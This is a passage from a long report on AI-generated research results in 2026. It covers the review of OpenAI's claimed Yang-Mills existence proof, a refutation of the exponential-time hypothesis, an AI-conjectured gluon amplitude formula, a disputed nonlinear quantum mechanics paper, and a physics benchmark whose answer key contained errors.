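1/g² = (11N/24π²) log(1/(aΛ)),

where Λ is a constant that sets the scale. N is 3 for the strong force, so each time a halves, 1/g² must rise by about 0.097. If g stayed the same, the field at one point would probably be related to the field only within a fixed number of grid steps. That distance shrinks to nothing along with the steps, so in the limit no two points would have anything to do with each other.

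The limit must also satisfy certain axioms. Roughly, they require that the same laws hold at every place and for every steadily moving observer, that no state has less energy than empty space, and that no influence travels faster than light. Mathematical physicists had already constructed theories that satisfy such axioms, but those theories were all simpler than Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions.

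### The missing half of the prize problem

Arthur Jaffe, one of the five physicists who examined OpenAI's proof, had written the official description of the Clay prize problem, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten. A solver must prove that a nontrivial Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap for every type of symmetry in a family called the compact simple groups. A theory has a mass gap if every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount Δ > 0 more energy than empty space. Electromagnetism on its own has no mass gap, because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy.

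Yang and Mills's equations also seem to describe carriers without mass, and this nearly stopped them from publishing. In a 2019 conversation recounted by DoNews, Yang recalled that the theory predicted a massless charged particle, which nobody had seen. They published anyway, partly because the theory was so beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had found something similar earlier but had not published it.

For the strong force, physicists expect interactions between gluons to produce a mass gap. In simulations, the lightest particle made only of gluons has nearly twice the mass of a proton, but nobody has proved that the continuous theory has a gap. OpenAI's theorem covers only the existence of the theory.

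According to Antipov, the theorem also does not establish that the limit is unique as the box becomes infinitely large. Uniqueness can fail in a magnet, for example, because below a certain temperature a large piece of iron can be magnetized in different directions depending on conditions at its edges, however far away they are. If Yang–Mills theory behaved like this, the construction could lead to several theories. The prize problem requires only that one such theory exist, so non-uniqueness would not undermine the claim of existence, but physicists usually speak of *the* Yang–Mills theory for a given symmetry.

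### The five readers

OpenAI approached Gross, who assembled and chaired the committee. 4 gravitons suspects that the company wanted the approval of an eminent theoretical physicist, since Gross is famous for asymptotic freedom and not for existence proofs. Jaffe and Michael Douglas had experience closer to the problem. Jaffe is a leading figure in making theories like Yang–Mills rigorous, and Douglas has followed progress on this problem for twenty years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are mathematically skilled physicists, but 4 gravitons knows of no direct connection between them and the topic.

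Jaffe was also a good choice because in the 1990s he and Frank Quinn had demanded "truth in advertising" from mathematicians who announced more than they had proved.

The committee's task went beyond pure Yang–Mills theory. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, where Gross works, describes it. The committee was to interpret an AI result on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and on "completions of the Standard Model", the current theory of all known particles. It first examined a subproblem, the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory.

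The committee titled its periodic reports *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. In the second, dated November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that they were comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. This comparison addresses the first of Buzzard's four questions, whether the formal statement matches the claim. The committee was also checking that the code agreed with the written proof. It attached a list of its rules and procedures and promised a full day's notice before releasing any AI-produced material.

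Comparing the code with the written proof is a lot of work. The written Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, in which Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches, is 166. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the plan on November 5 was to publish the Lean version first and the written proof later.

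On November 9, in what was probably its third statement, the committee announced that it would put the proof on the code-sharing site GitHub the next day. *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026) notes that part of the material was still missing. By November 12 the committee had also published its assessment, which confirmed the existence proof for pure Yang–Mills theory. According to Antipov, the committee had examined the formal statements and what they depended on, and checked that the code worked.

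The committee used OpenAI's model Astra to study the code, and its members admit that they still don't fully understand it. Sutherland's AI agent only had to run programs on the Riemann proof, but explaining what code means takes judgement, and a mistake by Astra could have misled the committee. The risk is greater for the long argument than for the final statements, which physicists can compare with the official problem themselves.

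### A theorem that was slightly too weak

The committee gave its main criticism in its fourth statement, on November 25. Douglas and colleagues had at first found OpenAI's formal test "a bit too weak", because it did not guarantee that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory rather than something else. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

The fourth statement does not describe these tests or identify the missing condition. But an existence theorem is only as strong as the conditions it places on the object, and the official problem gives some idea of what those conditions must rule out. Besides the general axioms, Jaffe and Witten require the following.

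| Condition | What could pass without it |
|---|---|
| The theory is nontrivial | A free theory, whose particles never affect one another |
| Its local quantities correspond to expressions in F that stay the same when one resets the clocks | An interacting theory of some other kind of field |
| At short distances it behaves as asymptotic freedom predicts | A theory with the right symmetry but the wrong short-distance behaviour |

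Free theories satisfy all the usual axioms and have textbook constructions only a few pages long. A formal theorem that establishes only the existence of a four-dimensional theory satisfying the axioms would therefore be true but almost worthless.

A theory in which particles interact on every lattice can still lose those interactions as the lattice spacing shrinks to zero. In 2021 Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that this happens to the standard lattice models of one of the simplest interacting fields in four dimensions. Physicists expect Yang–Mills theory to keep its interactions because of asymptotic freedom, but a formal theorem has to state, in some form, that it does.

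OpenAI's theorem was presumably much closer to the target than these examples, since the committee called it only a bit too weak. Lean's kernel would still have accepted it. As Douglas and colleagues put it, the hard question for a problem like this is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

The outcome for Yang–Mills theory was better than for Lech's conjecture, which OpenAI's code leaves unproved. The construction met stronger conditions than OpenAI had set. But the decision that the new tests were strong enough rests on the judgement of the five committee members until other specialists have examined it.

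The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much safer in this respect. It had been in Mathlib for some time when Alpöge's proof appeared, so nobody could have fitted the definition to the proof. For Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI supplied both the proof and the first version of the test, and the committee wrote its own tests after receiving the submission.

4 gravitons had expected this kind of trouble because, to an outsider, it looked like a subject where one person might be convinced they had solved the problem while another found the solution completely unsatisfactory. The author therefore thought AI would not settle the problem soon, but conceded in early November that this was probably wrong. The worry was still partly justified, since the committee found fault with what OpenAI counted as a solution. For the mass gap, physicists and mathematicians could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing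 on a formal statement before anyone announces a proof.

### Earlier work without credit

Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission does not properly credit the earlier work on which its construction rests. The best-known earlier attempt to construct the theory from a lattice is Tadeusz Bałaban's, published in a long series of technical papers in the 1980s. He showed that certain essential quantities stay bounded in a finite box as the lattice becomes finer. A new lattice construction would probably owe something to these papers, but Douglas and colleagues do not say which earlier work OpenAI failed to credit.

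Without names, readers cannot tell how serious the omission is. Leaving out a reference for a standard technique is careless, but an author can easily correct it. If the model took the decisive step from someone else's paper, its own contribution was smaller than the announcement suggested. In the First Proof answer on Möbius bands, the labels matched those in Schwartz's paper, so anyone could see how much ProofCouncil had taken from it.

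The committee intends to keep checking both correctness and attribution in any claimed proof it reviews. A Lean check cannot do both, and many journal referees do not try to. The work requires people who know the older literature well, and there are few of them. According to 4 gravitons, most physicists knew too little mathematics to work on this problem, and most mathematicians knew too little physics.

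### The dispute over secrecy

The committee kept the Lean proof to itself for fifteen days after OpenAI's announcement and took another fifteen to release the last of the material. In the meantime, nobody outside the committee could check the result. Antipov reports that some mathematicians criticized this closed procedure, in which OpenAI let a few invited physicists decide when everyone else could see the proof.

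Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge were also working on the problem and had posted unfinished work online. OpenAI gave a rough timeline that puts its own result before that post, so the company had claimed priority with a proof its competitors couldn't read.

Douglas and colleagues acknowledge good arguments on both sides. They had neither expected nor asked for OpenAI's material, and thought it their responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. They also wanted a policy they could apply to anyone. After seeing the weak theorem and the missing credit, they concluded that a short, fixed delay is worthwhile because it lets a committee release a proof with an account of what it does and does not establish. They point out that arXiv holds papers for a few days while moderators examine them.

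The comparison with arXiv is not very strong. Its moderators do not verify proofs, and an author who is tired of waiting can post the paper elsewhere. Outsiders might also have found the flaws that the committee found if they had had the code. OpenAI had published the code for Lech's conjecture, which allowed Kevin Buzzard to notice that it proved the wrong theorem.

On the other hand, when OpenAI released 722 papers in early October, nobody had prepared an explanation of them. Readers who downloaded the Yang–Mills code on November 10 at least had a committee's assessment within days.

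Most of the dispute arose because OpenAI announced a solution to half of a famous problem before the committee was ready, which left everyone to take the claim on trust. If the company had waited, a month of private review would have looked like ordinary refereeing. A fixed delay could work well if it applied to the announcement as well as the proof.

On November 25 the committee changed its policy. It still thinks checking material before release is valuable, but it now says the group that applies a delay should not also set the policy. It wants physicists to discuss the question openly, preferably with the backing of a professional society. Until they have, it will immediately release whatever OpenAI sends.

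### Released as received

The same day, the committee released all the OpenAI material it still held. It marked each item as unassessed and noted the problems it knew of. Its statement does not list the items, but most presumably concern OpenAI's broader claims from October.

The first of those is that quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to the pure theory, exists. DoNews reports that OpenAI also announced a unified theory that could describe the Standard Model down to extremely small distances. The Standard Model probably cannot be defined at every scale by itself, because part of the electromagnetic force grows stronger at short distances, so a larger theory would be needed there. But even a complete proof that the larger theory is consistent would not show that it describes nature, which only experiments can test.

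The committee's approval does not cover these claims. They raise the same question of whether the formal theorem is the announced one, which may be harder to answer here because a theory with more ingredients needs more definitions. The committee promises assessments when they are ready and plans to recruit more experts. It has also offered to review other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and has received several submissions, though it cannot promise to review them all. People who submitted work can still publish it at any time.

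### A more open examination

OpenAI announced its refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis on the same day, but that result caused much less argument about access. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported the next day that the manuscript and Lean code were both public.

Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the examination and recruited the hypothesis's originators, Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version the company sent "completely unreadable", so the team prepared a clearer one before releasing everything. These experts therefore also saw the proof before the public, but they avoided a quarrel because readers got the proof at the same time as the news.

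The formal statement was also easier to check, because the hypothesis concerns how long an algorithm needs to solve a puzzle, and theorists agree on how to define that. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a set of switches can be arranged to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result. The running time in the Lean statement is longer than the one in OpenAI's paper, but still short enough to refute the hypothesis. As with several other OpenAI results, the exact bound is supported only by the written proof.

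Szeider also calculated how large a puzzle must be before the algorithm does more than try every combination, which the paper does not mention. The version with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on any puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the rules of the puzzle). That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. The version in the main text needs even larger inputs, with at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. Many theorems show that a problem is hard if the exponential-time hypothesis is true. We can no longer conclude anything about those problems from these theorems, but nobody can solve a practical puzzle faster than before.

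The November 7 headline *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the result as awaiting a decision, which makes it sound less secure than it is. Lean has checked a correct formal statement, and *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model reached the same conclusion independently. The simpler proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali add support.

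The experts now mostly have to explain OpenAI's own argument. 许 reports that they planned to hold an online review meeting by the end of 2026, meet in person in 2027 and set up a working group to write a fully readable proof. The Yang–Mills committee also hopes to organize meetings, first for an extended group and eventually for the wider community. But it has 1,147 pages to explain and no simpler proof to start from.

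## Theoretical physics: a conjectured formula, a disputed paper and fifty unpublished problems

The Yang–Mills committee could run OpenAI's code before debating what it proved. Most theoretical physicists have no proof assistant, so they check results by recalculating them and comparing them with known results. These checks worked well on a formula for gluons that GPT-5.2 proposed in February 2026, but they had worked badly a few months earlier, when a journal accepted a paper whose main idea came from GPT-5 and whose central claim specialists soon rejected. In October 2026, physicists who tested AI systems on fifty unpublished calculations found that some of the mistakes were in their own answer key.

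### A formula for gluons

Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. They calculate an amplitude by adding up Feynman diagrams, one for each way the particles can interact. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but their sum is sometimes very simple. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes how it spins relative to its motion. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found a one-line formula for the sum of the "tree" diagrams, which contain no closed loops, when exactly two gluons have minus helicity.

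Physicists generally took the tree amplitude with only one minus gluon to be zero. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a gap in the usual argument. In that argument, one picks a reference direction that makes the polarization vectors of all n gluons perpendicular to one another, so each vector can contribute only by pairing with a momentum. A tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta, which is too few, so every diagram gives zero. But this choice of direction requires dividing by ⟨1a⟩ for each plus gluon a, where gluon 1 is the minus gluon, and that is impossible if ⟨1a⟩ is zero. When ⟨ij⟩ is zero for every pair of gluons, which the paper calls the half-collinear regime, the amplitude can be nonzero.

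This loophole does not open for real gluons in ordinary spacetime. It requires momenta that are complex numbers, or a mathematical setting called Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. In that setting, all that matters about each gluon is an arrow in a plane, and the n arrows add up to zero. Let s_ij be +1 if the shorter turn from arrow i to arrow j is clockwise and −1 if it is anticlockwise. The paper derives each amplitude from smaller ones and gives explicit results for up to six gluons. With some standard factors removed, the amplitude for four is

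A₁₂₃₄ = ½ (s₂₃ s₄₁ + s₁₂ s₃₄).

The formula for six has 32 terms. If one minus gluon comes in and n − 1 plus gluons go out, however, these formulas shrink to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the rule for every n, which is to multiply together

½ (s_{m,m+1} + s_{1,2…m})

for each m from 2 to n − 1. The second sign compares arrow 1 with the sum of arrows 2 to m. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the whole amplitude is too.

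According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), this proposal "broke the logjam". A stronger internal OpenAI model then proved the formula in 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. OpenAI described the output as a "formal proof", which led Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, to ask on the Lean community's forum what language it was in. The preprint contains an ordinary written proof in three steps. When the outgoing gluons all lie on one side, at least one condition in a certain product always fails, so the terms containing that product vanish. This leaves a single term in the rule for building large amplitudes from small ones. Because the arrows add up to zero, one can rewrite that term as the conjectured formula.

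### Checks from outside the proof

A proof that starts from a recursive rule inherits any mistake in the rule, so Guevara and colleagues also tested the formula against conditions that every gluon amplitude must meet.

One condition comes from treating gluon 1 as a photon. Photons do not interact with gluons, so the amplitudes for every position that particle 1 can take in the sequence must add up to zero. Suppose arrows 2, 3 and 4 are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 3). Arrow 1 must then be (−3, −4). The turns from 2 to 3, from 4 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 are all anticlockwise, so A₁₂₃₄ = ½(1 + 1) = 1. The same calculation gives −1 for the order 1, 3, 4, 2 and 0 for the order 1, 4, 2, 3. The three amplitudes add up to zero, as required, and GPT-5.2's product formula gives the same three values.

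Steven Weinberg's soft theorem provides another test. As the energy of the last gluon shrinks to zero, the amplitude must turn into the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by

½ (s_{n−1,n} + s_{n,1}).

The last factor in the new formula is ½(s_{n−1,n} + s_{1,2…n−1}). Arrows 2 to n − 1 add up to minus the sum of arrows 1 and n, and an arrow makes no turn relative to itself, so s_{1,2…n−1} equals s_{n,1}. This makes the last factor ½(s_{n−1,n} + s_{n,1}), exactly as Weinberg's theorem requires, and the other factors make up the formula for n − 1 gluons. A wrong guess would be unlikely to pass this test for every n. These checks and a proof that specialists can read leave little doubt about the formula, even without Lean.

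### How much the formula matters

Andrew Strominger of Harvard, one of the physicists on the paper, told the Harvard Gazette that the finding would interest "the cognoscenti in some sub-field of theoretical physics". Guevara and colleagues write that the role of these amplitudes in Yang–Mills theory is not yet understood. They think the amplitudes may resolve a puzzle about self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified version whose classical solutions are very rich even though its tree diagrams had seemed almost trivial. Physicists already knew that the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero in this regime, and the paper cites an earlier observation by Edward Witten about where single-minus amplitudes can be found.

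Two of the paper's authors, Alexandru Lupsasca and Kevin Weil, worked for OpenAI. Weil had made the mistaken announcement about ten Erdős problems four months earlier. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from the rival company Anthropic, nevertheless describes the result as genuinely new and raises the question of how far the method generalizes.

In *Extending single minus amplitudes to gravitons*, OpenAI describes giving GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asking it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. The result appeared in March as *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). The task was easier in one respect, because the model had a worked example to follow.

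Specialists have since treated the results as an exception to the old rule. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (August 2026) still derives the standard result that these amplitudes vanish for more than three particles, then notes that recent work has found nonzero expressions in the half-collinear regime.

### A paper that passed peer review

In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes over time. The theory is linear because the Hamiltonian does not depend on the state. In 1989 Weinberg asked what would happen if it did, for example through the average value of a measurable quantity. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that people could then use entangled particles to send signals faster than light. Most physicists lost interest in the idea, but David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran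 revived it in 2021 with a model designed to avoid such signals.

In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, asked whether any nonlinear theory of this type can be compatible with relativity. He had written a paper on a related question in 2014. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he recounts testing GPT-5 by asking about the 2014 paper. GPT-5 summarized it perfectly and then suggested an approach that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger had developed in the 1940s.

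Relativity has no universal "now". One can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and predictions should not depend on the choice. Tomonaga and Schwinger wrote an equation for pushing a slice forward a little at a single point. If two points x and y are so far apart that light cannot travel between them in time, then pushing at x before y must give the same state as pushing at y before x. Hsu's paper works out what this requires if one adds a state-dependent term N to the ordinary energy density H:

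[H(x), N(y)] + [N(x), H(y)] + [N(x), N(y)] + iħ (δ_yN(x) − δ_xN(y)) = 0.

Here [A, B] means AB − BA, and δ_yN(x) is the change in N at x caused by a push at y. The first three terms test whether operators at distant points commute, meaning their order makes no difference. The last term tests whether a push in one place alters the Hamiltonian in another.

Hsu applied this condition to three models. Kaplan and Rajendran's model failed, as did one in which the Hamiltonian at each point depends on averages across a region. Weinberg's model, in which the Hamiltonian at x depends only on an average at x, passed provided that measurements at distant points commute, a property called microcausality. Hsu then argued that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality and that Weinberg's model therefore also fails.

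*Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review. Hsu said he believed it was the first published theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promoted it. In the article's acknowledgements, however, Hsu wrote that he used GPT-5 and two other models primarily to check results, format the text and explore related work. A reader of Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* pointed out the discrepancy. Hsu disclosed GPT-5's role in full in a separate article, which the journal's readers might never see.

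### What the condition detects

Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London first thought that the paper was merely unnecessary, because Gisin and Polchinski had answered its question 35 years earlier. He published this view in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). After looking more closely, he added an update on December 7 about a more serious problem, and two days later he set out the objection in full in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that the condition tests whether a Hamiltonian is local, meaning that what happens at each point depends only on that point, and does not detect whether the theory is linear.

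| Hamiltonian | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes, if microcausality holds |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

The columns are the same, so the condition cannot distinguish linear theories from nonlinear ones. The local nonlinear theory, which Gisin and Polchinski had shown to allow faster-than-light signals, also satisfies the condition.

Their argument depends on entanglement, which plays no role in the condition. Suppose Alice and Bob share many pairs of particles whose spins always point in opposite directions, and Bob's Hamiltonian contains Weinberg's term λ⟨Z⟩Z, where ⟨Z⟩ is the average vertical spin of Bob's particle. This term makes his particle's spin rotate about the vertical axis at a speed proportional to ⟨Z⟩. Before any measurement, up and down are equally likely, so ⟨Z⟩ is zero and the spin does not rotate.

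Now Alice measures her particles along an axis tilted 45 degrees from the vertical. Each of Bob's spins immediately points along (1, 0, 1)/√2 or in the opposite direction, (−1, 0, −1)/√2. One has a positive ⟨Z⟩ and the other a negative one, so they rotate in opposite senses. After turning through an angle θ they point along

(cos θ, sin θ, 1)/√2 and (−cos θ, sin θ, −1)/√2.

The first and third coordinates cancel on average, but the second coordinates are equal. Over many pairs, Bob finds an average sideways spin of sin θ/√2, which would have been zero if Alice had done nothing. He therefore learns what she did before any light signal could reach him. Alice's and Bob's operators commute throughout, so checking only whether they commute will not reveal the problem.

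Lajos Diósi (2026), in his *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, disputed the other half of the paper, the claim that nonlinear evolution destroys microcausality. Hsu had argued that no single unitary operator (the kind that preserves total probability) can describe the evolution of every state. Diósi agrees, but points out that each starting state still has its own unitary operator, and that applying it to two commuting observables leaves them commuting. Microcausality therefore survives, Weinberg's local model satisfies the condition, and the paper's central claim is wrong. In September he treated the question more generally in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*.

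Oppenheim and Diósi draw different conclusions from this. Oppenheim says the local nonlinear theory violates relativity, because Alice's action instantly changes Bob's Hamiltonian. Diósi says the theory's equation respects relativity and the signals arise only when one adds measurements that collapse the state. But both reject the argument in Hsu's paper, for compatible reasons.

### Hsu's reply and the criterion's remaining use

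Hsu replied to Oppenheim in the comments on his post. He noted that Kaplan and Rajendran believe their model escapes Gisin and Polchinski's argument, but that it fails the new condition, so the condition might be "more powerful than you think". He added that physicists still propose state-dependent theories, that real impossibility proofs are notoriously hard to find, and that the question deserved a closer look using quantum field theory.

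This is a fair defence of the condition as a tool, but it doesn't justify the claim about nonlinear theories in general. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri takes a similar middle view in *AI's First Physics Paper*, which calls GPT-5's idea neat and says that ruling out Kaplan and Rajendran's model may be the disputed paper's most important result. The nonlocality in that model is easy to miss because it lies in how the Hamiltonian depends on the state. Oppenheim replies that Gisin and Polchinski's argument already covers the model.

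Kajuri also objected that the paper's starting equation may not be well defined. In the 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that, in more than two spacetime dimensions, there is generally no unitary operator connecting the states on two arbitrary slices, even for the simplest quantum field. Hsu replied that this obstruction concerns slices that are far apart, whereas his condition concerns tiny pushes. Kajuri had allowed that some version might survive, and neither settled the matter.

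A year later, at least some specialists regarded the dispute as over. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (November 2026) describes an argument, evidently Hsu's, as rebutted and gives Oppenheim's reading that the locality of the Hamiltonian is what matters.

### Why the checks missed it

Hsu tested GPT-5's work by using one copy of a model to propose each step and others to check it, and he took responsibility for the result himself. The referees also seem to have examined the paper seriously. An outline of Hsu's interview on the podcast *Manifold* calls the Kaplan–Rajendran model a "referee-driven test case", so a referee probably asked for it.

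A checker who reads a derivation line by line can miss a flaw in its purpose. The equation for the condition follows from its assumptions, but proving this in Lean would not have answered Oppenheim's objection. Formalization might have caught the error Diósi found, because "no microcausality" does not follow from "no single unitary operator".

Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then the leading models, to review the paper. None identified the error until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1 then readily agreed with him, but agreement given so easily adds little to a review. Hsu himself compared working with AI to collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss, as The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports.

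Readers found the problem within weeks, but this paper had attracted unusual attention because of its connection with GPT-5. Few specialists would have written detailed rebuttals of an ordinary article on nonlinear quantum mechanics. Woit fears that theoretical physics has no way to reject plausible but empty work and that AI will produce far more of it.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

AI systems became much better at physics over the following year. When the *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* appeared in February 2025, they did not solve most of its research-level problems. In 2026, Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru began work on a harder collection with Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind. The resulting paper, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), presents fifty problems from specialists in fields as different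 as fluid flow, bacterial ecology and black holes. A leading expert could solve a typical problem in about a day without AI, but someone from a neighbouring field would need much longer.

The problems were unpublished, like First Proof's, but each one requires an answer instead of a proof, and a program grades the answers. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem adapts a paper about black holes from five dimensions to four. A solver has to find the paper, rework its equations and solve them numerically without making errors at the end points, where the equations break down. Raju co-wrote the original paper, and the new version still took him about a day.

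One of the simpler problems is an example of a well-posed question. A microbe's abundance X fluctuates at random around a limit set by its environment. The problem gives two equations for the microbe's growth and requires that X have mean 1 and variance 1 in both. The solver must find how much more water to sample under the second equation than under the first for a 95% chance of catching at least one cell. Under the first, X follows an exponential distribution, so a sample of volume V contains no cells with probability 1/(1 + V), which is 5% when V = 19. The second makes very low abundances more common, and a numerical calculation gives a volume of about 61, or 3.2 times as much. The solver needs to know how to handle random processes, but whoever wrote the problem had already chosen the equations and decided what to ask.

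Five AI agents attempted all fifty problems, once with access to the web and once without.

| Agent's model | Correct with web access | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

In its run with web access, Astra received one prompt per problem and no hints. The run cost $116, or $2.37 per correct answer. Many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, yet most agents did about as well without the web. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized much of the literature. Weaker agents sometimes followed the literature too closely. In the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the original paper's formulas for five dimensions without adapting them to four.

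Each agent ran only once on each track, so differences of two or three problems may be due to chance. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, and Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that information leaked that way.

### Correcting the answer key

Astra's initial score was lower, at nearly 90%, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). When the team gave Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its response was that the humans had made the mistakes. The team then went back to the experts who had supplied the disputed problems. Chandra and colleagues write that in every case the expert found a subtle error in the original solution, and that the corrected answer agreed with Astra's. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin told Kagan-Kans that one of the wrong answers was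 his.

An expert who concedes an error in their own calculation is credible, since they know the problem best and have a reason to defend their answer. The answers were also numbers, so a physicist who corrected a calculation would be unlikely to arrive at Astra's figure by coincidence. But the experts knew Astra's answers before they rechecked their work, and the paper doesn't say how they rechecked it. The evidence would be stronger if another specialist had redone each disputed calculation without seeing either answer.

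The scores give some further support for the corrections. If "nearly 90%" means 44 out of 50, then five answers changed. Opus solved 46 problems, all of them among the 49 that Astra solved. Only 44 of those 49 had answers that never changed, so Opus's answers must have matched at least two of the corrected ones. A second model is a weaker check than a second physicist, because its training overlaps with Astra's.

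The team also rechecked only the problems where Astra disagreed with the key, so rechecking could raise the score but not lower it. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have checked them. This could easily have happened on a problem that the expert had solved with AI help. To estimate how often it did, the team could ask other physicists to recalculate a random sample of the answers on which Astra and the key agreed.

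With five errors in the answer key, a perfect solver would have scored 90%. A benchmark like this can distinguish between very good systems only if its key is more accurate than they are, and this key came from the best specialists the team could find. Chandra and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that other physics benchmarks have similar flaws, which may be why models score lower on some that look easier.

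Astra failed one problem, the only one that no other agent solved. Solvers see a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it. The person who set the problem started from the equation, so they knew something that solvers have to guess. The intended answer also plays on the wording of the question. Raju does not plan a second version of the benchmark.

Karch now gives Astra one of his old papers every day, and says it produces comments on nearly all of them. This is a big improvement on the models that reviewed Hsu's paper, though we can't tell from it whether Astra would have caught the flaw there. The errors in the answer key were slips within well-defined calculations, whereas Oppenheim objected that a calculation answered a different question from the one in the paper's title.

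### From calculation to research

Chandra and colleagues do not regard 49 out of 50 as a score for physics research. They write that physicists first construct theories, then look for good questions about them, and then turn those questions into calculations. Physicists have a problem with a checkable answer only at this late stage. If it proves too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler problem that is still interesting. In the team's experience, current agents are not good at changing direction like this, and when asked to suggest problems, they focus on details that people find dull. The team presents these as impressions, not measurements. It also notes that agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had in mathematics.

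The gluon paper fits this description. By the time GPT-5.2 Pro made its conjecture, the task was to continue a sequence of formulas. In Hsu's case, GPT-5 went further and proposed a research direction, and the problems began with that proposal.

Models score much lower on open problems. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because the decisive steps of a solution can be checked fairly clearly. GPT-6 Astra again did best, with an average of 14.0%, while the best open models solved between 5.5% and 6.7%. The gap between 14% and 98% does not measure the distance between calculation and research, because nobody knows how many of the 82 problems anyone could solve today. Solving about one in seven problems that specialists had left open is remarkable, but here too somebody else had already stated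 the problems clearly. Raju told Kagan-Kans that one can keep asking AI about open research, "but that's not an evaluation".

Better calculation should still help physicists test their theories, because they can test a theory only where they can work out what it predicts. Guevara and colleagues point out that the most precise agreement between particle theory and experiment took over half a century of analytic and numerical work. An agent that does a day's expert calculation for the price of a coffee could let physicists compare many more predictions with measurements.

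A theoretical calculation cannot replace a measurement. Weinberg titled his 1989 paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics *Testing quantum mechanics*, and if an experiment found a nonlinear effect, physicists would have to take it seriously even if it contradicted their theorems. One TheoPhysEval problem is to calculate how quickly axions turn into photons inside a solid with given properties. Physicists have proposed axions but never detected one, and the answer in the key is correct even if axions do not exist.

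## What verified results show about general competence

The TheoPhysEval team published every score, so readers can see GPT-6 Astra's one failure as well as its 49 successes. Most of the famous AI results in mathematics came without a list of failures. A proof assistant's kernel can establish that a proof is valid, but judging a system's competence from its valid proofs also requires knowing how many attempts it made and who helped it.

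### Ten successes out of how many?

Suppose a company publishes ten valid proofs. If its system attempted ten problems, its success rate is 100%. If it attempted a thousand, the rate is 1%. The ten proofs would look the same in either case. A system with a 1% chance of solving each problem would solve at least ten out of a thousand slightly more than half the time, so the company wouldn't have to be lucky to get ten proofs this way.

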